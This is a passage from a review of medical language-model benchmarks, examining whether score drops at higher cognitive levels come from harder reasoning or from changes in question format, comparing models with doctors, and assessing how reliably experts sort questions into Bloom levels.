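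Zhao and colleagues divided the criteria for the laboratory reports into six stages and averaged the ten systems' scores on each.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Notice the relevant and abnormal results | 77.0% |
| Calculation | Work out an index or clinical score and interpret it | 39.2% |
| Matching evidence | State the medical rule that applies and name a source for it | 16.5% |
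| Applying evidence | Use the rule to judge this patient's diagnosis or risk | 36.6% |
| Recommendation | Propose suitable next steps | 16.0% |
| Avoiding critical errors | Make none of the listed dangerous mistakes | 95.5% |

For the patient with fatty liver disease, a model may identify the abnormal liver tests but not calculate FIB-4, an index that uses age, platelet count and two liver enzymes to estimate the risk of scarring. Without the index, the model has little basis for deciding whether the patient needs a scan or a specialist.

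Every system scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which is odd because a model should have to find the right rule before it can apply it. Zhao and colleagues give a likely reason. An answer had to name a source, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, to earn the points for matching, but the models were prompted only to interpret the case. A model could use the correct threshold, reach the correct conclusion and still lose those points because it didn't cite anything.

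They defend the requirement by arguing that a named source lets a doctor check the advice. It is reasonable to want this from a medical assistant, but the test questions should state the requirement. The effect on the total score could be large, since matching evidence accounts for about a third of the criteria that can earn points. The low score for recommendations may have a similar cause, although most doctors would expect an interpretation of worrying results to include some advice on what to do next.

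The low score for calculation is better evidence of a real weakness. The level is meant to test, among other things, whether a system recognises that several results on a report can be combined into a useful index, and nobody would expect the prompt to mention this. Even here, the systems' scores ranged from 19% to 62%.

#### Longer answers score higher

A longer answer is more likely to include the points in the marking scheme. To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to about a third of the scenarios and reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. On average, each extra 1,000 characters raised the score by 5.8 points. Some of that gain probably reflects better answers, because a model that writes more may also take more into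 account.

The researchers then adjusted all ten systems' scores for answer length. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the shortest answers, rose from 31.3% to 34.1% on the laboratory reports, while OpenEvidence fell from 44.7% to 42.4%. The ranking did not change on the reports and changed only slightly on the scenarios.

Answer length does not explain the fall in scores from scenarios to laboratory reports either. The median answer to a report was about 580 characters longer than the median for a scenario, so any advantage from length should have raised scores on the reports.

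Another language model marked the answers. Its marks matched those of the majority of three physicians in 94.5% of 1,296 marking decisions about laboratory reports. Individual physicians agreed with a reference based on their colleagues' judgments 92.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same check for the scenarios.

#### What the fall can mean

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model that can recall guidelines will not necessarily use evidence well for a particular patient. Their results support this modest claim. They do not attribute the whole fall in scores to harder thinking, because the formats and marking schemes also differ between levels.

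The levels also test different medical content. A model may answer 99% of the guideline questions correctly and still be unable to recall the rule needed for a particular laboratory report, because no guideline question covered it. The guideline questions also name the guideline to be recalled, which makes recall easier. To show that a model can recall a rule but fails to apply it, researchers would have to test both recall and application of the same rule.

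Scores may also be too low for models that rely on sound medical advice from outside China. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether 29% on the laboratory reports is poor. Doctors interpreting the same reports might also leave out the name of the guideline.

### Doctors and models on the same tests

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, do have scores for doctors. Their benchmark, GPBench, has three parts:

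- **Exam questions:** 3,661 multiple-choice questions, most of them from existing Chinese question sets.
- **Written cases:** 70 real outpatient records, from which the model or doctor has to produce a diagnosis and a treatment plan.
- **Patient interviews:** the same 70 cases, with a language model playing the patient and answering only what it is asked.

The written cases test application, since the record contains the history and test results. The interviews test the first part of multi-step decision-making, because someone has to choose the questions. A panel of experienced general practitioners marked both out of 100.

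Six general practitioners took the tests, two from each of three experience groups. They answered 200 of the exam questions and all of the cases. The table compares them with five of the ten models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

| | Exam questions | Written cases | Patient interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, over 10 years' experience | 63.0% | 87.1 | 77.8 |
| Doctors, 5 to 10 years | 62.4% | 85.8 | 76.6 |
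| Doctors, under 5 years | 68.3% | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7% | 81.8 | Not scored |
| o1-preview | 79.2% | 74.2 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.8% | 70.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 76.0 | 51.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1% | 73.4 | 53.7 |

Scores do not always fall as the level rises. GPT-4o did better on the written cases than on the exam questions, and so did every group of doctors, by 13 to 24 points. However, exam answers are marked right or wrong, while written cases earn partial credit under a marking scheme, so 76 points on one scale need not be equivalent to 76% on the other.

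Comparing models with doctors on the same test avoids this problem. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the most experienced doctors by 16 points on the exam questions, but trailed them by 13 points on the written cases and 23 in the interviews. If the upper levels were simply harder or more strictly marked, the doctors' scores should have fallen too. These models were weaker, relative to doctors, at the tasks closer to practice.

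The doctors show a similar pattern. Those with more than ten years' experience scored slightly lower than the least experienced group on the exam questions, but 16 points higher in the interviews. This may be because experienced doctors have forgotten some of what they learned from textbooks but have interviewed thousands of patients. With only two doctors in each group, though, the pattern may just reflect who took part.

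Li and colleagues describe a poor interview in which o1-preview did not properly ask a patient with abdominal pain how severe the pain was, whether it spread, or what made it better or worse. The answers help distinguish appendicitis from gallbladder inflammation. The model checked for vomiting and fever but didn't ask what the vomit looked like or whether the patient had chills.

The interview score depends on more than the choice of questions. The marking scheme gives 30 of its 100 points for interviewing skill and professionalism, such as using simple language and not interrupting. The benchmark also limited interviews to ten rounds of questions and told models to ask one question at a time, so a model that asked separately about each of the 13 kinds of information in the marking scheme could not have covered them all. DeepSeek-R1 has no interview score because it often failed to follow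 the instructions.

On the written cases, some models invented details. Qwen2.5-72B diagnosed one patient with "acute appendicitis Grade 0" and made up a grade or stage in 42 of the 43 cases that Li and colleagues checked for this error. Treatment plans were also weak, and only DeepSeek-R1 scored above 70 for them. These are failures of application, because the model was given the patient's record.

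Such results do not necessarily describe current systems. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which also has to request its information, diagnosed far more of the difficult cases in SDBench than physicians did. GPBench is still a useful model for other researchers because it tests doctors at every level. Without their scores, o1-preview's drop from 79% to 55% would be very hard to interpret.

### Comparing scores from different benchmarks

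Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) give the broadest estimate of the fall in scores in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published between 2017 and 2025, and classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixed. They report that leading models score 84% to 90% on knowledge but 45% to 69% on practice, and they call this definitive evidence that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical competence.

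Gong and colleagues report a gap of 39 to 45 points between knowledge and practice scores, but this makes the evidence for a drop look stronger than it is. They use the lowest practice score, and the gap to the highest is only 15 to 21 points. Their detailed table also lists lower knowledge scores, with the best models at 78.6% on MedQA and 72.4% on MedMCQA. The highest practice score is 69.7%, which is 2.7 points below the MedMCQA result.

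The practice scores come from different models on different tasks. Claude 3.5 completed 69.7% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, which requires a model to work with electronic patient records. OpenAI's o3 earned 60% of the points in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations in which language models grade the responses against criteria written by physicians. On DiagnosisArena, which contains difficult cases from medical journals, o3-mini gave the right diagnosis 45.8% of the time. Averaging or subtracting these scores has no clear meaning, because one counts completed tasks, another counts points and the third counts correct diagnoses.

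Moving a few benchmarks between the knowledge and practice groups could also change the size of the gap considerably. Gong and colleagues count a set of Swedish licensing questions as a practice test. They count MedXpertQA as a knowledge test, although DeepSeek-R1 scored only 37.5% on the benchmark's knowledge-heavy questions in Thapa and colleagues' study.

DiagnosisArena is the clearest case of a low score that does not show poor performance. On the same cases, o3-mini scored 45.8% and practising physicians averaged about 20%. The model's score is the lowest in the practice range, so using it produces the largest version of the gap.

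Gong and colleagues say in the body of their review that they have low certainty in comparisons of performance across benchmarks, because the measures, models and reporting standards vary so much. They do not repeat this caution in their conclusion. The review is good evidence that researchers have built many kinds of medical test and that models score much lower on some than on others, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the level of thinking.

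Testing the same model on every task removes one of these differences. *MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a benchmark of Chinese medical tasks. The best model overall, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 87.8% at understanding medical records, which mostly means extracting facts such as symptoms and drugs. It scored 61.3% on tasks for patients, such as interpreting a report or choosing the right hospital department.

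This looks like another fall from simple processing to realistic use, as He and colleagues describe it. But here the patient tasks are multiple-choice, which usually makes a test easier, while the record tasks require the model to write its own answers. Open-ended answers therefore cannot explain the lower score on the patient tasks.

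## Does the level or the question format cause the fall?

The benchmarks by Zhou et al. and Zhao et al. both change the question format as the cognitive level rises, from multiple choice at the lowest level to answers in the model's own words at the highest. A model that reasoned equally well at every level could therefore still score lower at the higher levels if it relied on seeing the correct answer among the options.

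Some researchers have kept the multiple-choice format and sorted the questions by cognitive level, while others have kept the questions and changed how the model has to answer them. Changing the format has usually affected scores much more than changing the level, although some of the largest falls are partly due to how researchers altered the questions.

### Multiple-choice questions sorted by level

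*Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,956 questions from a question bank for neurologists. It used Bloom's taxonomy to divide the questions into lower-order ones, which require remembering or basic understanding, and higher-order ones, which require applying, analysing or evaluating. GPT-4 answered 88.5% of the lower-order questions correctly and 82.0% of the higher-order ones.

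Souto, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, sorted 1,041 questions from Brazilian exams in the same way. They found gaps of 4.1 points for GPT-4 and 2.5 points for GPT-4o, neither large enough to rule out chance.

In the third study, the strongest models did better on the higher-order questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 new questions written by neurologists, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. GPT-5 scored 82% on the lower-order questions and 86% on the higher-order ones.

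| Question set | Who answered | Lower-order | Higher-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology question bank (1,956 questions) | GPT-3.5 | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| | GPT-4 | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| | Human users | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Brazilian residency exams (1,041) | GPT-4 | 83.4% | 79.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| New neurology questions (107) | Claude (first version) | 66.0% | 47.4% |
| | GPT-4 | 68.0% | 68.4% |
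| | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| | Neurology residents | 66.4% | 63.5% |

In the two larger studies, the gap was therefore roughly 3 to 9 points. Bazoge found a similar gap of about four points for o3 on French exam questions. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o's score fell 22 points from the lowest level to the middle one. Those scores are corrected for guessing, which enlarges differences, but the same correction would widen GPT-4's neurology gap only from 6.5 points to about 8 if every question had five options.

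In the first study, users of the question bank did equally well on both groups of questions, so GPT-4's lower score on the higher-order questions can't be explained by those questions being harder for people. GPT-4 may have been worse at applying knowledge than at remembering it. Length is another possible explanation, because the questions that the models got wrong were longer on average, while people did very slightly better on longer questions.

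The third study is too small to establish that the gap has reversed. With 50 lower-order and 57 higher-order questions, the margin of error on GPT-5's four-point difference is about 14 points either way. But a second result from Souto and colleagues points in the same direction. They took the 92 questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had missed and gave them to three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview got 63.5% of the higher-order questions right and 40.0% of the lower-order ones, and o3 got 59.6% and 32.5%.

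One plausible explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a higher-order question if it reasons for longer, but can't recover a fact it never learned. If so, training models to reason has closed much of the gap between recall and application on multiple-choice questions. However, the 92 questions are an unusual sample because two earlier models had failed all of them, and some may have wrong answer keys.

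These studies hold the format constant but not the medical content. In the Brazilian exams, GPT-4o scored 10 points lower on higher-order questions in internal medicine and 3 points higher on them in surgery. The mix of specialties does not explain the overall gap, because the gaps within the five specialties still average about 4 points for GPT-4 and 3 for GPT-4o. Individual topics could still differ within a specialty.

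Any gap between newer models' scores on lower-order and higher-order questions would also be small on a saturated exam such as MedQA. If a model answers 97% of an exam correctly and half the questions are higher-order, its scores on the two halves can't differ by more than six points.

None of the three studies tests multi-step decision-making. Their higher-order questions give the model the findings and require one choice, so they can show how performance changes between recall and application, but not how well a model performs when it has to investigate a patient itself.

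### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, once with the four options and once without them. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model's accuracy fell by between 24 and 40 points.

Blind guessing accounts for only about 6 of the 31 points, since correcting the multiple-choice average for it gives 76.4%. If the models could also answer with options every question they got right without them, then they picked the right option on nearly two-thirds of the questions they had failed without options. A model that could only narrow four options to two, and then guessed, would get about half of those questions right.

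Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the open answers, and its marking seems to have been sound. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

The questions are a bigger problem, because some of them make no sense without options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a child's lower second molar. Many statements about that tooth are true, and a model that gives one of them will be marked wrong unless it matches the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from every question in the three sets, so part of the 31-point fall comes from questions like this. Such questions can't explain the whole fall, because the models also lost roughly 28 points on average on MedBullets, which consists of patient cases.

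A second study, *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller falls. The researchers had a language model decide which exam questions could work without options and rewrite those as open questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.7% on the multiple-choice questions to 49.2% on the open ones, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 54.7% to 47.0%. The researchers were surprised that seven of the fifteen models scored more than three points higher on the open questions.

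The two studies' results differ most for MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, it lost 40 points without options, the largest fall of the twelve models. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' study, it gained 6 points, from 37.1% to 43.2%. The comparison is rough because the second study used harder question sets, and its open questions were only those that remained after the conversion. Still, the difference suggests that the size of the fall depends heavily on how researchers remove the options.

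Some low multiple-choice scores in the second study were probably failures to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 13.4% with options and 43.2% without them. Seeing the correct answer among the options shouldn't lower a model's score, so Qwen2.5-7B probably often replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, its multiple-choice score underestimates its knowledge rather than inflating it.

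Taveekitworachai and colleagues also let the models give a ranked list of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the right answer in 68.5% of its lists, which averaged between three and four items. Naming several answers gives a model more chances to be right, but the result also shows partial knowledge, because the model often listed the right answer below another one.

### When the right answer is missing

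Zhou and colleagues' models did worst when the task was to detect that the right answer was missing from the options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar change to MedQA without claiming to raise the cognitive level. It replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

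DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29, a loss of 38 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should not be affected, because the medical content is the same. They conclude from the falls that models match familiar patterns.

That may be part of it, but the test is also biased. "None of the other answers" was the right choice for all 68 altered questions, so a model could score 100% by always picking it, and one that knew the medicine but chose it only as a last resort would score badly. The test needed a second group of questions in which that option appeared and was wrong. Zhou and colleagues balanced their version by including the right answer among the options in half the questions, and the models they tested still scored very low.

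Bedi and colleagues left out 32 questions. The clinician checked whether the new option was correct, so many of the 32 presumably still had another acceptable option after the intended answer was removed. If so, an automated conversion like Zhou and colleagues' could contain many faulty questions.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, repeated the experiment with newer models and on a much larger scale. They altered about 26,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. In some, they replaced the right answer with a statement that none of the answers was correct, and in others they removed the options. They rewrote the rest so that the model had to pick every correct answer or statement, with no credit for an incomplete set.

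Qwen3.5-122B, the best of 21 models on the altered questions, scored 28 points lower on them than on the originals in English and 31 points lower in Polish. These drops combine the effects of all the changes, so they don't show how much of the loss came from missing answers. All-or-nothing scoring would lower the result even for a model that knew most of each answer.

Lasik and colleagues' check of their marking also gives reason for caution about the open-ended scores. Six medical experts judged a sample of 1,200 open answers and discarded 167 because the question was unclear or invalid. Such questions make the scores too low. On the 743 answers left after further exclusions, the language model that did the marking accepted 270 and the experts 220, and this leniency makes the scores too high.

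### A model that knows half the answer

Partial knowledge alone can produce a fall like this. Suppose a model has narrowed the possible answers to the MedQA question about pain on urinating to two infections, chlamydia (the right answer) and syphilis.

On the original question, it is right half the time, so its chance-corrected accuracy is

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33, or 33%.

In statement validation, the model judges one true statement and one false one. The true statement names chlamydia. The model can't rule it out, tosses a coin, and is right half the time. The false statement names one of the three wrong options. The model confidently rejects two of them and tosses a coin over the third, so it is right

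2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 of the time.

The average of 1/2 and 5/6 is 2/3. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the corrected score is (0.667 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is again 33%.

In answer existence judgment, the model has to determine whether the right answer is on the list. When chlamydia is listed, the model can't rule out two of the infections. When another infection replaces chlamydia, at least one plausible infection remains. The model therefore always answers yes, so it is right half the time and its corrected score is zero.

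| Task | Raw accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 50% | 33% |
| Statement validation, tossing a coin when unsure | 67% | 33% |
| Statement validation, accepting anything plausible | 83% | 67% |
| Answer existence judgment | 50% | 0% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, and no task requires more reasoning about the patient than the others. In the third row, the score depends heavily on how the model guesses. It doubles if the model accepts every statement it can't rule out, because the model then gets all the true statements and two-thirds of the false ones right.

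Half-knowledge of this kind does not fully explain Zhou and colleagues' results. GPT-4o scored 71% on their original questions. If it knew some answers outright and guessed between two options on the rest, it must have known about 42% outright. It should then have scored at least that high on answer existence judgment, but it scored 22%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 6%.

A better explanation may be that choosing the best option and judging whether it is good enough are different skills. A model that always ranked the right answer first but accepted the best option on any list would score 100% on multiple choice and zero on answer existence judgment. Multiple-choice training would reward only the first skill.

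### How much the wrong options matter

The wrong options can change a score as much as the right one. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 preprint, Gu, Fu and colleagues ran a stress test that altered medical questions that come with images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026. Clinicians picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

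GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these questions correctly. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, but kept the picture, the question and the right answer the same, its score rose to 90.9%. This gain of about 25 points is larger than any gap that the Bloom-sorted studies found between levels.

GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the images, well above chance. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options, its score fell to exactly 20%. The original wrong options had evidently helped the model guess. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so a model can use the similarities to infer the answer. It may also remember a published question from its options.

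Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown", a change that bears on the missing-answer experiments. With the picture missing, GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, even though "Unknown" might have seemed the natural choice. They conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weak wrong option rather than as a way to decline to answer. The size of the gain fits this conclusion well, since ruling out one of five options raises the success rate of random guessing from 20% to 25%.

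GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 3.4% without the images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the safer response when an essential image is missing, but it counts as a failure under the scoring rule.

### From vignettes to conversations

Johri and colleagues developed CRAFT-MD to test whether a model can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis, according to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. The framework turns a vignette into an interview with a patient simulated by a language model. GPT-4 did significantly worse on MedQA diagnosis questions as interviews than in their usual multiple-choice format.

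Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neurosurgery in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*. Using the same 218 text-only questions throughout, they separately varied whether GPT-4o saw answer options and whether it read a vignette or had to ask for the information. GPT-4o could question only the patient in one kind of conversation, while in the other it could also request examination findings, scan reports and laboratory results from a second program.

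| How GPT-4o got the information | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Conversation with the patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Conversation with the patient, plus test results on request | 67.4% | 61.8% |

The middle row makes a conversation look much harder than it is. Almost three-quarters of the questions included findings that a patient can't usually supply, such as scans or reflexes, and GPT-4o asked for them in only about a third of cases. In 11% of cases, the simulated patient talked normally even though the vignette described someone who should have been unable to.

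The top and bottom rows are a fairer comparison. Having to gather information lowered GPT-4o's score by 22 points with answer options and 17 points without them. Removing the options lowered it by 11 points with a complete vignette and 6 points in the fuller conversation. On these questions, then, having to gather information lowered the score more than removing the options did.

This is the best evidence here that a higher level can lower scores by itself. Scores fell by about 20 points even though the questions and the way of answering stayed the same. Switching to a conversation changes the format, but it also makes the model choose what to find out, which is the first part of multi-step decision-making. Some of the loss could come from trouble keeping track of about twenty messages rather than from trouble choosing the right questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may lose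 less.

Ten neurosurgery residents answered eight questions between them in the fuller conversations. Without answer options, the residents gave the right diagnosis 70.0% of the time, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o on the same questions. With options, the residents and GPT-4o did about equally well. Eight questions are far too few for a reliable comparison, but the pattern suggests that removing the options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than the residents'.

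### Is the format part of the job?

Zhou and colleagues could reply that these changes of format make their upper levels realistic. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues more generally that many clinical tasks require someone to retrieve and formulate an answer unaided, which people also find harder than recognising one. On this view, a model that scores 82% with options and 51% without them should be judged by the 51% for most clinical purposes.

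The reply is also persuasive for missing answers. A doctor who suspects gallstones or a stomach ulcer has to notice when neither fits. A medical AI assistant that always endorses the best candidate on the list could be dangerous, especially because doctors may follow it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians who saw an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it, even when it contradicted their first impression.

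Doctors need to answer questions without being given options, but that doesn't make doing so a higher-level cognitive skill. They also have to recall plain facts unaided, such as the dose of a drug in an emergency. Asking where the pain of appendicitis settles is still a recall question when no options are offered. If a benchmark offers options at the recall level and removes them at higher levels, it counts difficulty in producing an answer as difficulty in applying knowledge. A hospital that wanted to fix the weakness would then try to improve how the model applies knowledge, when the problem is producing answers without options.

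Other effects of format have no counterpart in medicine. Lasik and colleagues found that some models favoured whichever letter the instructions had used as a sample answer. This preference doesn't reflect clinical skill, but it can raise or lower a score at any level. Other examples are scoring programs that can't parse an answer and questions that make no sense without their options.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues concluded from research on people that the task matters more than the answer format, but we can't safely assume the same of language models. The results above suggest that switching from multiple-choice to open questions can change a model's score by 10 to 30 points and change which model scores highest.

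### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the effect of level from the effect of format, researchers would have to test every level in every format, using the same medical facts. The three alkaptonuria questions could supply the levels: one starts from the name of the disease, one from a full description of the patient, and one from only a sore shoulder.

At each level, some models would see five options, others a list that might lack the right answer, and others no options. The correct enzyme would be the same in all nine versions. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) suggests a way to extend the range of formats, by ordering them according to the number of possible answers. A true-or-false question has two, a multiple-choice question has a handful, and a question asking for a disease code has about 70,000.

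If only the level mattered, a model might score 90% on recall and 70% on application in either format. It might instead score 90% with options and 60% without them at all three levels if only the format mattered. Both could also contribute. Sangwon and colleagues found that removing options lowered GPT-4o's score by 11 points when it had a full vignette and by 31 points when it could get information only by talking to the patient, which suggests that options help more when the model has less information. All their questions asked for a diagnosis or the site of the disease, so the study had no recall questions for comparison.

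A few precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Length:** the recall question should include the same description of the patient as the application question, with the diagnosis added. Otherwise the application question will be longer, and length alone may lower the score.
- **Missing answers:** the right answer should be present in half of the lists, so that a model can't succeed by always accepting or always rejecting them.
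- **Conversation:** one group of models should receive the full vignette in small pieces over many turns, without having to ask for anything. This would show how much of the loss comes from a long exchange.
- **Doctors:** some should answer questions in all nine versions. If their scores fall as much as the models' do, the questions may simply be harder or badly written.

The experiment would also have to be large. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, researchers need roughly 1,000 questions at each level to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap. They could use fewer if they tested the same facts at every level and compared the answers fact by fact. Almomani and colleagues had 107 questions in all, about different facts at each level, so their reversed gap could easily be due to chance.

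## Can test questions be sorted reliably into levels that build on one another?

An experiment that separates level from format works only if researchers can agree on the level of each question. If two experts label the same questions differently, the gap between recall and application scores depends partly on who did the labelling. Levels that build on one another must also each require the level below. Educational researchers have tested both ideas on people. Experts often agree fairly well on labels, but the evidence that the levels build on one another is weak.

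### How often experts agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions that two people label the same way, but some of those matches happen by chance. Suppose two examiners, Anna and Ben, sort 100 exam questions into recall and application.

| | Ben: recall | Ben: application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: recall | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Anna: application | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

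They agree on 70 questions. But Anna calls 60% of the questions recall and Ben calls 70% recall. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would say "recall" for 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the questions and "application" for 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so they would agree on 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35.

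A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Zhou and colleagues' correction for guessing has the same form. *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) lists two common scales for describing kappa values. On one, 0.35 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On the other, anything below 0.40 is "poor".

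Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the questions belong to one level, as in MedMCQA. Two people who each label a random 90% of the questions "recall" will agree on about 82% of them, but their kappa will be near zero.

Coleman reviewed 21 studies, most of which used Bloom's taxonomy, and found at least moderate agreement in more than half. The table shows her figures for medicine and related subjects, plus two later results. The medical school exam comes from *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, and the set of 159 biology questions from *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*.

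| What the raters labelled | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 83 questions from a clinical course | 2 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Medical school exam questions | 2 | 0.78 |
| 159 biology questions | 3 | 0.70 |
| 585 biology questions, some from medical courses and the medical school admission test | 3 | 0.53 |
| 308 journal entries by medical students | 3 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| Essay questions from one veterinary module | 4 | 0.28 to 0.60 |
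| Essay questions from another veterinary module | 5 | Below 0.40 |

The two highest results probably overstate how well raters who hadn't worked together would agree. For the clinical course, the figure comes from comparing each rater's labels with the ones the pair settled on after discussion, so each rater helped set the standard they were measured against. For the medical school exam, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two raters are only one level apart. Coleman also warns that many studies don't explain how they calculated agreement and that journals are less likely to publish poor results.

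People do not always agree with themselves either. In one Swedish study that Coleman reviewed, four teachers labelled 35 mathematics objectives twice, some months apart. On average, they chose the same label only 25% of the time. Four assessment experts did so 51% of the time.

Two questions from the clinical course show how disagreements about level can arise. In *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, Palmer and Devitt (2007) describe a 68-year-old man who has his third gallbladder inflammation in two years and had a heart attack a month ago. The student has to decide how to treat him and when to operate, and few people would call this recall. In the other question, an obese 16-year-old girl has acute pancreatitis, and the student has to name the most likely cause. Palmer and Devitt label this recall only. But a student who remembers that gallstones and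 alcohol are common causes still has to use the girl's age and weight to choose between them, which another examiner could reasonably call application.

A question's wording does not reliably indicate its level. The study of 940 biology questions found no clear relationship between words such as "explain" or "evaluate" and the thinking a question required. Sorting a large benchmark automatically by its verbs may therefore misclassify questions, and rephrasing a question may not raise its level.

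#### Merging the levels

Raters classify questions more accurately when there are fewer levels. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, Karpen and Welch (2016) asked pharmacy teachers to classify six sample questions, each written for a particular Bloom level. The teachers chose the intended level 46.0% of the time. When Karpen and Welch merged the six levels into three, accuracy rose to 81.8%.

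Part of that rise is automatic, because random labelling would be right 17% of the time with six levels and 33% with three. Karpen and Welch chose the three groups after seeing which levels the teachers confused on those six questions, so the rest of the rise may be smaller on other questions. The teachers' agreement with one another on the original six levels was only 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

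A later study, *A Multidisciplinary Assessment of Faculty Accuracy and Reliability with Bloom's Taxonomy*, applied the same three groups to 30 questions. Accuracy was again higher than with six levels, and it was also higher than when each level was merged with its neighbour. Agreement between teachers remained low, regardless of their experience.

Merging levels creates another difficulty because researchers group them differently. Karpen and Welch use three groups: knowledge; comprehension and application; and analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The pharmacy school in *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions* groups knowledge with comprehension, application with analysis, and synthesis with evaluation. An analysis question is therefore in the top group in the first scheme and the middle group in the second.

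Two-level schemes also draw the line in different places. The medical school exam study counts only remembering as lower-order, while Schubert and colleagues' neurology study also includes basic understanding. A "higher-order" score from one study may therefore cover questions classed as lower-order in another, so readers should check the definitions before comparing the gaps between lower- and higher-order scores.

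Thapa and colleagues' classifier, which separates knowledge questions from reasoning questions, performs about as well as a typical human rater. With chance agreement at 50%, its kappa against the existing labels is 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the medical expert.

Wrong labels tend to make a real gap between levels look smaller. Suppose a model scores 90% on true recall questions and 80% on true application questions, but a fifth of the questions under each label belong under the other. It will score 88% on the questions labelled recall and 82% on those labelled application, so the gap will appear to be six points instead of ten. Some of the small gaps measured between lower-order and higher-order questions may therefore be underestimates.

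#### Questions that models write or label

Raters reach high agreement more easily when they know each question's intended level. In *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated multiple-choice questions with Bloom's Taxonomy* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote 300 questions on head and neck anatomy, with a set number for each Bloom level. Two dentists rated from 1 to 5 how well each question fitted its intended level. Their weighted kappa was between 0.74 and 0.86.

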